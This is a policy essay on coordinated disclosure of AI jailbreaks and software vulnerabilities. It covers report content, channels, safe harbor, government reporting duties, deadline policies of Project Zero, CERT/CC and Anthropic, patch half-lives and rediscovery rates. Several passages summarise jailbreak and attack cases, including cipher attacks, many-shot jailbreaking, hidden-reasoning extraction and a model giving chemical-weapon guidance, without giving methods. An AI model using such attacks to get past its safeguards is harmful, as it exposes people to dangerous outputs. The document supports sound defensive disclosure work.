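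Anthropic's cyber program works differently. Finders can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and the program explicitly lets them report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the program after the government forced Fable 5 offline in June. The timing supports them, but a better reason for treating the two subjects differently is that vendors can patch the software flaws a cyber jailbreak turns up, whereas instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. That lasting danger justifies permanent silence about the harmful answers and perhaps the exact prompts, but not stopping a finder from saying that the jailbreak existed or from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

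A developer may not answer a report even if it has an address for receiving them. xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report, which included screenshots of several extremely harmful responses and redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. Two months earlier, xAI had fixed a flaw called Whisper Leak after outsiders reported it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted chat from the pattern of the traffic. xAI could evidently act on an outside report, at least when the problem resembled an ordinary security flaw and Microsoft was helping with the notifications.

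Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, because a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence later. That is plausible, but an outsider couldn't tell whether developers were afraid of lawsuits or just had no time to read their messages.

Google's argument that jailbreaks need long-term work has some support, since Lent and colleagues point out that a real fix may require prohibitively expensive retraining. For the shorter term, the evidence favors Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that developers can block whole classes of jailbreaks. Anthropic's extra step against many-shot jailbreaking worked well in tests, and its new classifier for Fable 5 was ready within weeks. Both sides could be right, but even a developer that expects a fix to take years needs to know which attacks are succeeding now, so slow repairs are a poor reason to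 refuse reports.

### Making the report

A good report lets the developer reproduce the problem without asking for more details. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard form that gives the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they also want the report to include how often the model produces them. "It worked in 37 of 50 attempts" is much more useful to a developer than "it worked", because the developer can repeat the test after the fix and compare the results.

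The model's name is rarely enough to identify the system a flaw affects. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts in *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that "Claude", for example, covers many versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms don't collect these details in a standard way, so the finder has to volunteer them. Recipients also said they need to know whether the flaw is already public or about to be, but only two of the 12 systems collect this information. A report should therefore state the planned publication date and list everyone else who has received it.

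Showing what an attacker could do with the flaw also helps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) concerns the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. A researcher named Green disclosed the original weakness in May 2026 and said the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. A second team then scanned public datasets, recovered secrets from the hidden reasoning in them and sent the providers its preliminary findings with full technical details. Every model provider acknowledged the second report, and the attack stopped working. The demonstration of harm probably explains the different response, though this is a single case and the second team may have been better known or more persistent.

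A report must never include sexual images of children produced by a model, because possessing or sending them may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their own tool asks about such material at the start and directs users who have it to the appropriate authorities.

The right channel depends on the finding. A flaw in the software around the model, such as one that exposes other users' data, should go to the developer's security program, which has staff and procedures for it. A jailbreak should go to whatever channel the developer has named for model safety. Google's vulnerability program recognizes four categories of prompt attack, accepts three and sends content violations elsewhere, so it is worth reading a program's rules before assuming that a finding is out of scope.

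*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case where the named channels didn't work well. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, and got no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers, whose addresses they found on published papers, and were assured that the detailed report would reach the relevant teams. They reported to OpenAI through its content form, and support staff thanked them and passed the report on. For Google, they could only use the reporting function inside Gemini, which they did twice. They have held back their findings for now to give the companies time. Writing to individuals is a reasonable next step when an official address fails, but it favors people who know whom to ask.

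When a finding affects several developers, the finder should notify all of them on the same day and give them the same publication date. Otherwise the last one to hear has the least time to respond, and an early fix by one company may alert attackers while the others are still exposed. For *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a paper on AI agents that buy things, the researchers notified the three affected projects on July 6, 2026, and set one embargo for all of them until October 4. Google's program declined the reports about its project, and the other two projects had not responded when the researchers posted their preprint, so they left out the exact code locations and the working attacks.

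A non-disclosure agreement may prevent the finder from warning a second developer, so the finder should check every program's terms before sending anything, and first use the channels that don't require one. For open-weight models, the only contact may be a small team or the site that hosts the files. Lent and colleagues suggest opening an issue on the hosting platform, but anyone can usually read issues, so the first message should ask for a private contact and leave out the details.

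A coordinator is most useful when there are too many vendors for the finder to manage, when a vendor doesn't answer, or when the finder wants to stay anonymous. In the Whisper Leak case, the researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response center. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defenses by October. But even with Microsoft's help, the researchers couldn't get every provider to act. Some declined, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers published in November.

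### Protecting finders and sharing reports

Testing a model's safeguards usually breaks the developer's rules, because testers have to ask for things the rules forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They wrote that some researchers chose safer but less important topics as a result, and others showed their findings only to close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

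They propose two protections. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. A technical safe harbor would also protect their accounts, either by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. This matters because a researcher without an account can't continue the work, even if nobody sues. Neither protection binds prosecutors. Under US Justice Department guidelines since 2022, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but as Lent and colleagues note, the policy is not law.

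In 2025 a group of 34 researchers, including Longpre and Appel, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from training data suppliers to app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The center would help most with flaws that carry over from one model to another, because a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

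FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that a coalition of university researchers released in July 2026, is a partial version of the idea. The finder answers as few as six required questions, and the tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report. It then suggests recipients based on the affected model, and the finder can send the same submission to any or all of them, including developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. The tool doesn't keep copies by default, so an attacker who broke into it wouldn't find a collection of unfixed flaws.

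FLARE-AI replaces several forms with one, which saves real work. Systems in the survey had between 7 questions, on OpenAI's security form, and 53, on a form run by MITRE, a US research nonprofit. But developers can still ignore the reports FLARE-AI delivers, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse with more authority. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them, and notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would report how long each developer took to fix its model. Those figures might push slow developers to fix their models sooner, much as Project Zero's deadlines have pushed software vendors. One weakness of the plan is that the clearinghouse would hold the details of many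 unfixed jailbreaks, which would attract thieves. Another is that the labs it judged would fund its bounties. In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements to cover only harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected labs, a change any company could make on its own.

### Telling governments

Governments increasingly expect to be told about flaws too, and some now require it. In the European Union, reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026. According to the September 6 issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within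 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day deadline. The duty falls on the manufacturer, not the finder, but a finder who sends a vendor evidence of real attacks can expect European agencies to know within days, even under an embargo.

China's rule covers more. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) summarizes regulations in force since September 2021, under which vendors must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available or share them with any foreign organization except the vendor. They can therefore warn a foreign vendor but not a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC. If the vendor never produces a fix, researchers can never publish, so vendors can stall as they did under CERT/CC's early policy.

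The US executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on cooperation from developers. The June 28 issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the order directs several agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems find. The clearinghouse is meant to confirm that the flaws are real, keep scanning efforts from interfering with each other and coordinate patches. A White House office is separately writing a framework for disclosing sensitive AI findings that could be used for both attack and defense. As of late June, nobody had said what legal protection finders would have. The order also calls for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government up to 30 days with new models before release.

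Telling a government can reduce the harm from a flaw. An agency can privately warn hospitals and power companies, and it can pressure a vendor that ignores a lone researcher. But many governments also break into computers, and one that learns of an unpatched flaw may use it. Telling a government also means more people know about the flaw, which makes a leak more likely.

Disclosure hazard can fall even as victims become worse off. The obscure flaw in the earlier example would do $1 million of damage if the finder kept quiet and $30 million if the finder published, for a hazard of $29 million. Suppose the finder tells a government, and the government's hackers use the flaw to do another $10 million of damage. Keeping quiet would now lead to $11 million of damage. If publishing would still lead to $30 million, the hazard has fallen to $19 million, but only because keeping quiet has become more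 harmful. The victims are $10 million worse off than if the government had never known.

By this reasoning the European rule adds fairly little danger, because it applies only once attackers have the flaw. The Chinese rule is riskier because it can give a government the details of flaws that nobody else has found, before a patch exists. The American clearinghouse could also receive reports of such flaws. Since the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting US systems, the risk depends largely on which officials can see the reports and what they may do with them.

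A government may respond to a jailbreak by restricting the model, as the US government did with Fable 5. That might be right for a severe jailbreak, but it cuts off defenders along with attackers. A finder who has a choice can tell the developer first, then give a government agency the product's name, the likely harm and the planned publication date. The agency can warn people without the full method, which it needs only if it wants to reproduce the finding.

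## Setting the deadline

Finders should state their publication date when they send the report. Most set that date by a standing policy, and the policies in force in December 2026 give vendors between two weeks and four months.

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and publishes the details 30 days after the release, under its *90+30 policy*. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which pays independent researchers for flaws and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days under its *Disclosure Policy*. The linux-distros mailing list privately warns the people who package Linux systems about flaws, which can be kept private for at most 14 days under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

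OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also set rules for the flaws these AI companies find in other people's software. Anthropic's deadlines will change on January 1, 2027.

| Finder or coordinator | Deadline for a fix | When the clock starts | If attackers are using the flaw | Wait between fix and full details |
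|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | Report to the vendor | 7 days | 30 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First attempt to contact the vendor | Sooner, with no fixed number | No set wait |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Vendor's response | No general rule | No set wait |
| linux-distros (Openwall) | 14 days at most, under 7 preferred | First message to the list | No separate rule | 1 to 30 days, for exploits only |
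| OpenAI | None | Does not apply | May publish without consent | No set wait |
| Anthropic, reports before January 1, 2027 | 90 days | Report to the vendor | 7 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Report to the vendor | 7 days | 30 days |

### How the clocks run

The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. CERT/CC counts from its first attempt to reach the vendor, so a vendor that overlooks the email loses time. ZDI starts its 120 days only once the vendor has answered. In the nginx case, Xint's report took 11 days to reach the developers. A 30-day deadline counted from submission would have expired three days before the patch, while one counted from receipt would have left eight days to spare.

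The 14-day limit on linux-distros is much shorter than Project Zero's 90 days, but the list's members usually have less to do. Openwall asks finders to contact the software's own developers first, so that a fix is ready for the members to apply. From January to October 2026, the list handled 139 reports with a median embargo of 6.7 days, according to Openwall's statistics, although one embargo in June lasted 57.7 days. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide, the kernel's own security team starts any embargo when a fix becomes available. A finder who deals with both groups may therefore have to keep track of two embargo periods.

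A fixed date can also conflict with a vendor's release schedule. In January 2015 Google published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft had planned to patch them. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's security response center, criticized Google's tactics on the company's blog. A month later Project Zero began offering a 14-day grace period to vendors that commit to releasing a patch within that time. It still publishes the details by day 120. If a vendor patches on day 47, its users have 30 days to install the fix before the details come out on day 77, but if it patches on day 104, they have only 16.

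Project Zero reports that Google has extended the deadline beyond the grace period in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days. CERT/CC also allows more time when a repair requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

If attackers are already using a flaw, keeping it secret mostly keeps the victims uninformed, so Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both cut the deadline to seven days. Project Zero may allow three more days, and Anthropic seven more if the maintainer is working on the fix. Four of Project Zero's ten exceptions to its deadlines were for flaws under attack, and those four exceptions took between 23 and 101 days.

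A vendor that never replies usually gets less time. ZDI writes again after five business days, may turn to an intermediary after five more, and may publish 15 business days after the first message. This gives a silent vendor about three weeks, compared with four months for one that responds. Under RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*, silent vendors get 14 days and those that answer can get up to 45. The firm chose 14 days because, in 95% of its past attempts, a vendor that had not answered by then was unlikely to answer at all. Anthropic instead takes the flaw to an outside coordinator and publishes when the normal deadline expires. It currently goes to the coordinator after 30 days of silence, and from January will do so after 15.

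Waiting to publish full details after a fix is released gives users time to install the patch. Project Zero thinks 30 days is long enough because attackers study patches and quickly work out the flaw without the published details, while defenders rarely have the resources for the same analysis. On linux-distros, as soon as the embargo ends, the finder must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw, but may hold back a working exploit for up to a month.

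If the patch doesn't work, ZDI gives the vendor 30 days if the flaw is critical and attackers are using it or are about to. It gives 60 days for other critical and high-severity flaws if the first patch offers some protection, and 90 days for the rest.

OpenAI uses few of these rules. It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are exploiting the flaw or if the vendor is unresponsive or not diligent enough. This makes it easy to allow more time for a difficult repair. But the vendor is under less pressure than it would be with a fixed deadline, because it can't tell when OpenAI will decide to publish without its consent.

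### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Before the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) had a deadline, vendors had left unfixed about 120 flaws that it had reported, some for as long as three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI then gave vendors six months and later cut the limit to 120 days. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, ZDI credits the cut with helping to reduce the time vendors took to fix flaws. But ZDI was judging its own policy, and vendors may have been speeding up anyway.

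Project Zero's larger record covers 1,927 flaws between February 13, 2015, when grace periods became available, and July 29, 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days. Of the remaining 298, vendors fixed 238 (80%) during the two-week grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Vendors seem to have been working toward the deadline, but many of the late fixes may have been nearly finished on day 90, because Project Zero grants the extra time only when the vendor has committed to a release.

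The tally can't show how quickly the same vendors would have worked with no deadline, or with one of 30 or 60 days. Comparing published flaws with flaws that stayed private helps answer that question.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006; revised journal version 2010) made that comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

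This is better evidence that publicity makes vendors hurry, but it still isn't an experiment. Finders decide which flaws to publish at once, and they may have picked flaws that were easier to fix or that attackers already knew about. The study also measured what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to work by threatening it. A vendor that hurries once a flaw is public probably has reason to hurry beforehand too, but how much may depend on whether it believes the finder will publish.

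Both sets of figures are also limited because they measure patches, not attacks. If a deadline brings a thousand patches forward by a month and exposes a few dozen unpatched flaws, users are probably better off, but neither set of figures is enough to confirm that.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem with any more urgency. This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. But the sample included only exploited flaws, so it left out any that a vendor fixed quickly after publication and nobody attacked. The analysis also concerned the release of exploit code, and a finder can publish a flaw at the deadline without releasing any.

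### Announcing that a report exists

Since July 29, 2025, Project Zero has been testing a policy of announcing each flaw report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but reveals nothing about the flaw itself. Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding flaws, is following the same policy.

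Tim Willis, who announced the trial, wants to shorten the "upstream patch gap". A chip company may fix its driver promptly, but phone owners remain exposed until phone makers include the fix in their updates. If phone makers know somebody has reported a flaw in the driver, they can ask the chip company about it and prepare.

The objection is that the announcements tell attackers where to look. Willis replies that Project Zero withholds anything that would materially help someone find the flaw. Project Zero also argues that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that, say, Android's media server has one.

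That is reasonable for a single announcement, but a long list reveals more. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero listed 44 open reports, and 30 of them concerned Apple's image-handling code. Someone with a limited budget and an AI tool for finding flaws could reasonably decide to run it on that code. Experienced attackers have targeted image code for years, so the list probably adds little for them. It may help newcomers more, and they have better tools now than when the trial began.

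Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that an announcement with no indication of severity could easily cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

Google also publishes its own failures. In early November 2026 the list showed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. In Project Zero's list for 2025, three flaws in BigWave, another Google component, took 199 to 201 days to fix. However, Google still chooses which companies' products its researchers examine.

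It is too early to say whether the trial has helped users. Project Zero hoped to track each fix to a user's device, but of the 57 reports from 2026 that it had closed by November 3, only 11 have a date for the first device known to be protected. In one case, Samsung fixed an image flaw on October 7, 2025, and the first phone known to have received the fix got it three weeks later.

### The move to 30 days

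During 2026 several organizations decided that a 90-day disclosure deadline was too long. One was GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux. In a July post, GNOME (2026) observed that its maintainers either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or never fixed it, so nobody was working on the flaw for most of the 90 days. Contributors who weren't regular maintainers sometimes fixed a flaw after it was published. GNOME cut its deadline to 30 days for flaws reported from August 1.

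GNOME's experience suggests that deadlines can do more than put pressure on maintainers. If a maintainer has no time or interest, publishing the flaw lets somebody else repair it. This works only with software that outsiders can change, so it supports short deadlines more strongly for open source than for commercial products.

Anthropic announced a similar change on November 16. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to reports sent on or after January 1, 2027, and earlier reports keep their original deadlines.

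Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on January 4, 2027. If no patch appears, it will publish on February 3, rather than April 4 as under the old rule. If the maintainers release a patch on January 24, Anthropic will tell the public about the flaw then and generally publish the full technical details on February 23, rather than March 10 as under the old rule.

Anthropic's reason is that the old deadline rested on two assumptions that no longer hold. The first was that people write fixes at human speed, but AI models can now help. The second was that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Rediscovery is the stronger reason for a short deadline, because if other people are likely to find the flaw within weeks, each extra month of silence protects users less. Faster repairs make a short deadline easier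 to meet, but a vendor that can patch in a week can already do so under a 90-day deadline.

Anthropic makes exceptions for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or those that require a change to an internet standard, and agrees a schedule for them with the vendor. A vendor that is making progress can also ask for 14 more days. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer can usually get 45 days instead of 30 by rating a flaw as medium instead of high.

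The change does not cover findings that no person has reviewed. Many of these come from OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic sends AI-generated reports directly to open-source projects that have signed up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those findings, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

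Anthropic has not always enforced its existing 90-day deadline either. Some of the serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unfixed or at least unpublished, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it puts the reports on its public dashboard.

CERT/CC has used a 45-day limit since announcing it on a security mailing list (CERT/CC, 2000), and has long resisted shortening it. It says that 45 days is already tough for a large organization and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem."

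Project Zero's 2026 list gives some idea of who could meet the new limits. Vendors dealt with 19 of the 57 closed reports within 30 days and 29 within 45. They had 90 days and may not have hurried, so they could probably have dealt with more reports within the new limits. Vendors still differed widely. The Linux kernel's developers took 7 to 31 days over five reports, and the maintainers of FreeType, a text-drawing library, took four days or less over each of four. Samsung's phone division took 36 to 77 days. Anthropic looks for flaws in open-source software, and in closed-source products only with permission, so the kernel and FreeType are better guides than Samsung to how its new deadline will work.

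### The maintainers' workload

Maintainers object that reports are arriving faster than they can deal with them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who handles flaws for several large open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Those projects already had a 90-day limit, but Stanley wrote the next day that their processes were "bursting at the seams". A shorter deadline would give the same maintainers less time for each report, and those who couldn't keep up would see more of their flaws published before they were fixed.

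Few people may be doing this work. At GNOME, one person had tracked security reports since 2020 on a wiki page that he updated by hand. In the post announcing the 30-day deadline, he said he was tired of the job and would stop taking on new reports in November. Nobody had yet agreed to replace him.

Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure. It promises to send guidance with every report, to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Maintainers can also apply for six months of free access to Claude and for regular scans of their code.

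Agreeing on a pace is probably the most useful of these, because it limits the total work and not just the effort per flaw. But it also delays some reports, and the 30 days don't include that delay because the clock starts only when Anthropic sends the report. If Anthropic has found 60 flaws in a project that can handle ten a month, the last ones will wait five months before their 30 days begin, and other people can find them throughout. The exception is flaws under attack, which Anthropic reports immediately.

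Supplying a patch helps only if writing it was the slow part. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the slow part is now working out which reported flaws are real. Under its main policy, Anthropic has a person confirm each finding, which saves maintainers some of that checking if they trust the result. Stanley thought that maintainers should avoid using language models to write patches for embargoed flaws, because the companies behind the models may train on the prompts and so make the flaws easier for other users to find. Maintainers who follow this advice give up some of the speed that Anthropic is counting on.

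### Treating AI-found flaws as public

Some maintainers have concluded that AI has made the deadline pointless for many flaws. Under the Linux kernel's rules, anyone who found a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". The kernel's security team says several researchers regularly report the same AI-found bug, often on the same day.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, defended the rule because reporters cannot see what others have already sent to a private list, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates. He wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret," according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. A developer in the kernel list's *Documentation* discussion thought it very likely that somebody might already be using such a flaw.

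Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, reached much the same view. He argues that maintainers used to owe finders a prompt reply in return for their insight and silence, but that both have lost most of their value now that anyone can run a model and get the same results. Attackers don't need to read a finder's post if they can ask their own model. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws too.

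The weak step in this argument is inferring that others have found a flaw because they can find it. Valsorda himself thinks attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in working out which of a model's findings are real. If so, a flaw may sit among an attacker's unchecked results for weeks, and a public report would let the attacker identify it as real. The kernel's developers seem to recognize this, because they ask finders to say only that they have code that triggers the bug, and not to post it. If these flaws were already fully public, posting the code would do little harm.

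GNOME rejected the kernel's approach as "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to fix everything urgently. GNOME gives all flaws the same 30-day deadline, partly because reporters rarely say whether they used AI. A rule that depends on how a flaw was found also gives reporters a reason not to say how they found it.

Which AI the finder used also matters. Duplicate reports are good evidence that a flaw is within reach of tools that anyone can buy. They are much weaker evidence about a flaw that took a restricted model such as Mythos 5, or weeks of expert work on top of a model's output, to find. Before choosing a deadline, a finder can run a few widely available models on the same code, without hints. If they find the flaw quickly, a long embargo will do little to keep it from attackers. If they repeatedly miss it, the finder has a better case for giving the maintainers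 the full 30 or 90 days.

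## How fast the hazard of a software flaw falls

The hazard of disclosing a software flaw changes as users install the fix, as other people find the same flaw, and as attackers get faster at building working attacks from what they know. Patching lowers the hazard by making people safer, since each patched machine is one fewer target for someone who reads the finder's report. Rediscovery by criminals also lowers it, but only because they will then do damage whether or not the finder publishes.

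Faster exploitation makes disclosing a flaw more hazardous before a fix is public, but may make it less hazardous afterwards, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and have less need of the report.

Unless there is a workaround, exposure (the share of systems on which a flaw still works) stays at 100% until the vendor releases a fix, however long the finder delays disclosure.

### How fast users install a fix

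The half-life of exposure is the time users take to fix half of the vulnerable systems. If they patch at a steady rate, exposure t days after the fix is

E(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life in days. With a half-life of 10 days, half of the systems are still vulnerable after 10 days, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30.

The largest recent dataset is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which tracked repairs of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists flaws attackers are already using. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion anonymized records and gives its own account of them in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). In 2025, 35% of instances (one flaw on one machine) were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024.

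If organizations patched a constant fraction of the remaining instances each day, having 35% still open after 28 days would mean a half-life of 28 ÷ log₂(1/0.35), or about 18.5 days. The 2024 figure gives about 15 days. Each estimate uses a single point on its curve, but both roughly agree with a figure from CISO Platform, a site for security executives, which says that 60 to 70% of instances stay open after seven days even in strong programs. Organizations therefore patch half of the instances sometime between day 7 and day 28.

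The formula underestimates how many systems stay vulnerable. With a half-life of 18.5 days, only about 3% should still be vulnerable after 90 days, but Abbasi reports a long tail of 9%, or roughly 47 million instances that nobody is on course to fix. No reasonable delay protects them, because they will still be vulnerable whenever the finder publishes.

Organizations closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. But the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. His totals for the whole period are slightly more encouraging than the comparison with 2024. The backlog at day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million, but the share of instances still open at that point fell from 45% to 35%.

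Verizon also reports a median of 43 days for "full resolution", up from 32 the year before, and says organizations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. These figures look worse than an 18-day half-life because they count a flaw as fixed only when an organization has patched every affected system. An organization that has patched 99 of its 100 servers has removed nearly all of its exposure but has not fully resolved the flaw.

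A finder should adjust the 18-day figure before using it. The count starts when CISA lists a flaw, which may be well after the patch came out, and organizations had already fixed 12.1% of the 2025 instances by then. The catalog also contains only flaws under attack, which administrators have the most reason to fix, so an ordinary flaw probably stays unpatched for longer. But a browser that updates itself should be patched much sooner than a company's servers. If the vendor has data on how quickly its users installed the last few updates, those data are a better guide than any average.

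### How soon someone else finds the flaw

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that the value of a report depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the vendor's own experts did. Nobody can observe this likelihood directly, because attackers don't announce what they find. Two studies from 2017 used different proxies for it and got very different answers.

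*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws behind them, which were in the products of 64 vendors. The exploits came from a private research group, nicknamed BUSBY, which the study used as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The group had kept the flaws secret so that it could use them.

To measure rediscovery, the study divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, it counted the flaws in the group that other people had found and made public, then removed them from the group. The rediscovery rate is the median share removed per interval. It was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, 5.7% for one-year intervals and 40% over the full 14 years. On average, a flaw took 6.9 years to become public, although a quarter became public within about a year and a half.

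Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead studied flaws reported to vendors. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party also reported it. They included only high- and critical-severity flaws, except in OpenSSL, an encryption library, where they also included medium-severity ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rediscovery rate |
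|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most duplicate reports arrived early. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate within a month and 10.2% within a year. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 21.9%. Some of this clustering comes from the method. People stop reporting a flaw once there is a public patch, so the counts leave out later rediscoveries, including those by attackers.

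These counts depend heavily on good records. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that the first version of the study counted many Chrome duplicates filed by Google's automatic testing system, as well as repeat reports from the same person. After a manual check, the Chrome and Firefox rates each fell by about three percentage points. Records can also miss duplicate discoveries. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

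Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the flaws they examined. RAND's flaws belonged to skilled people who had a reason to pick ones that others would miss. In Chrome, Firefox and Android, large numbers of researchers search the same code, many of them hoping for a bounty. Easier flaws also seem to have more duplicates. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a duplicate 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next tier down.

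The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a second private report to Google, whereas RAND counted a flaw only after it became public. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, RAND's figures would not have changed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this criticism at the time, noting that critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and use it in secret.

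The higher rates are the better guide for someone reporting a flaw in a popular product, because that person has used much the same methods as everyone else searching it. Someone who spent a year finding an obscure flaw is closer to RAND's case. Neither study gives the chance that a criminal finds the flaw. That chance could be lower than the duplicate rate if most searchers are honest, or higher if many are hostile.

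### Duplicate reports in 2026

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching. In 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy expensive goods for nothing. The shop replied that ten other researchers had reported it over the previous six weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*. A colleague told Anand that people using language models were finding the same flaws almost simultaneously. An engineer who sorts incoming reports said that each new flaw brings "a wave of duplicate reports within days".

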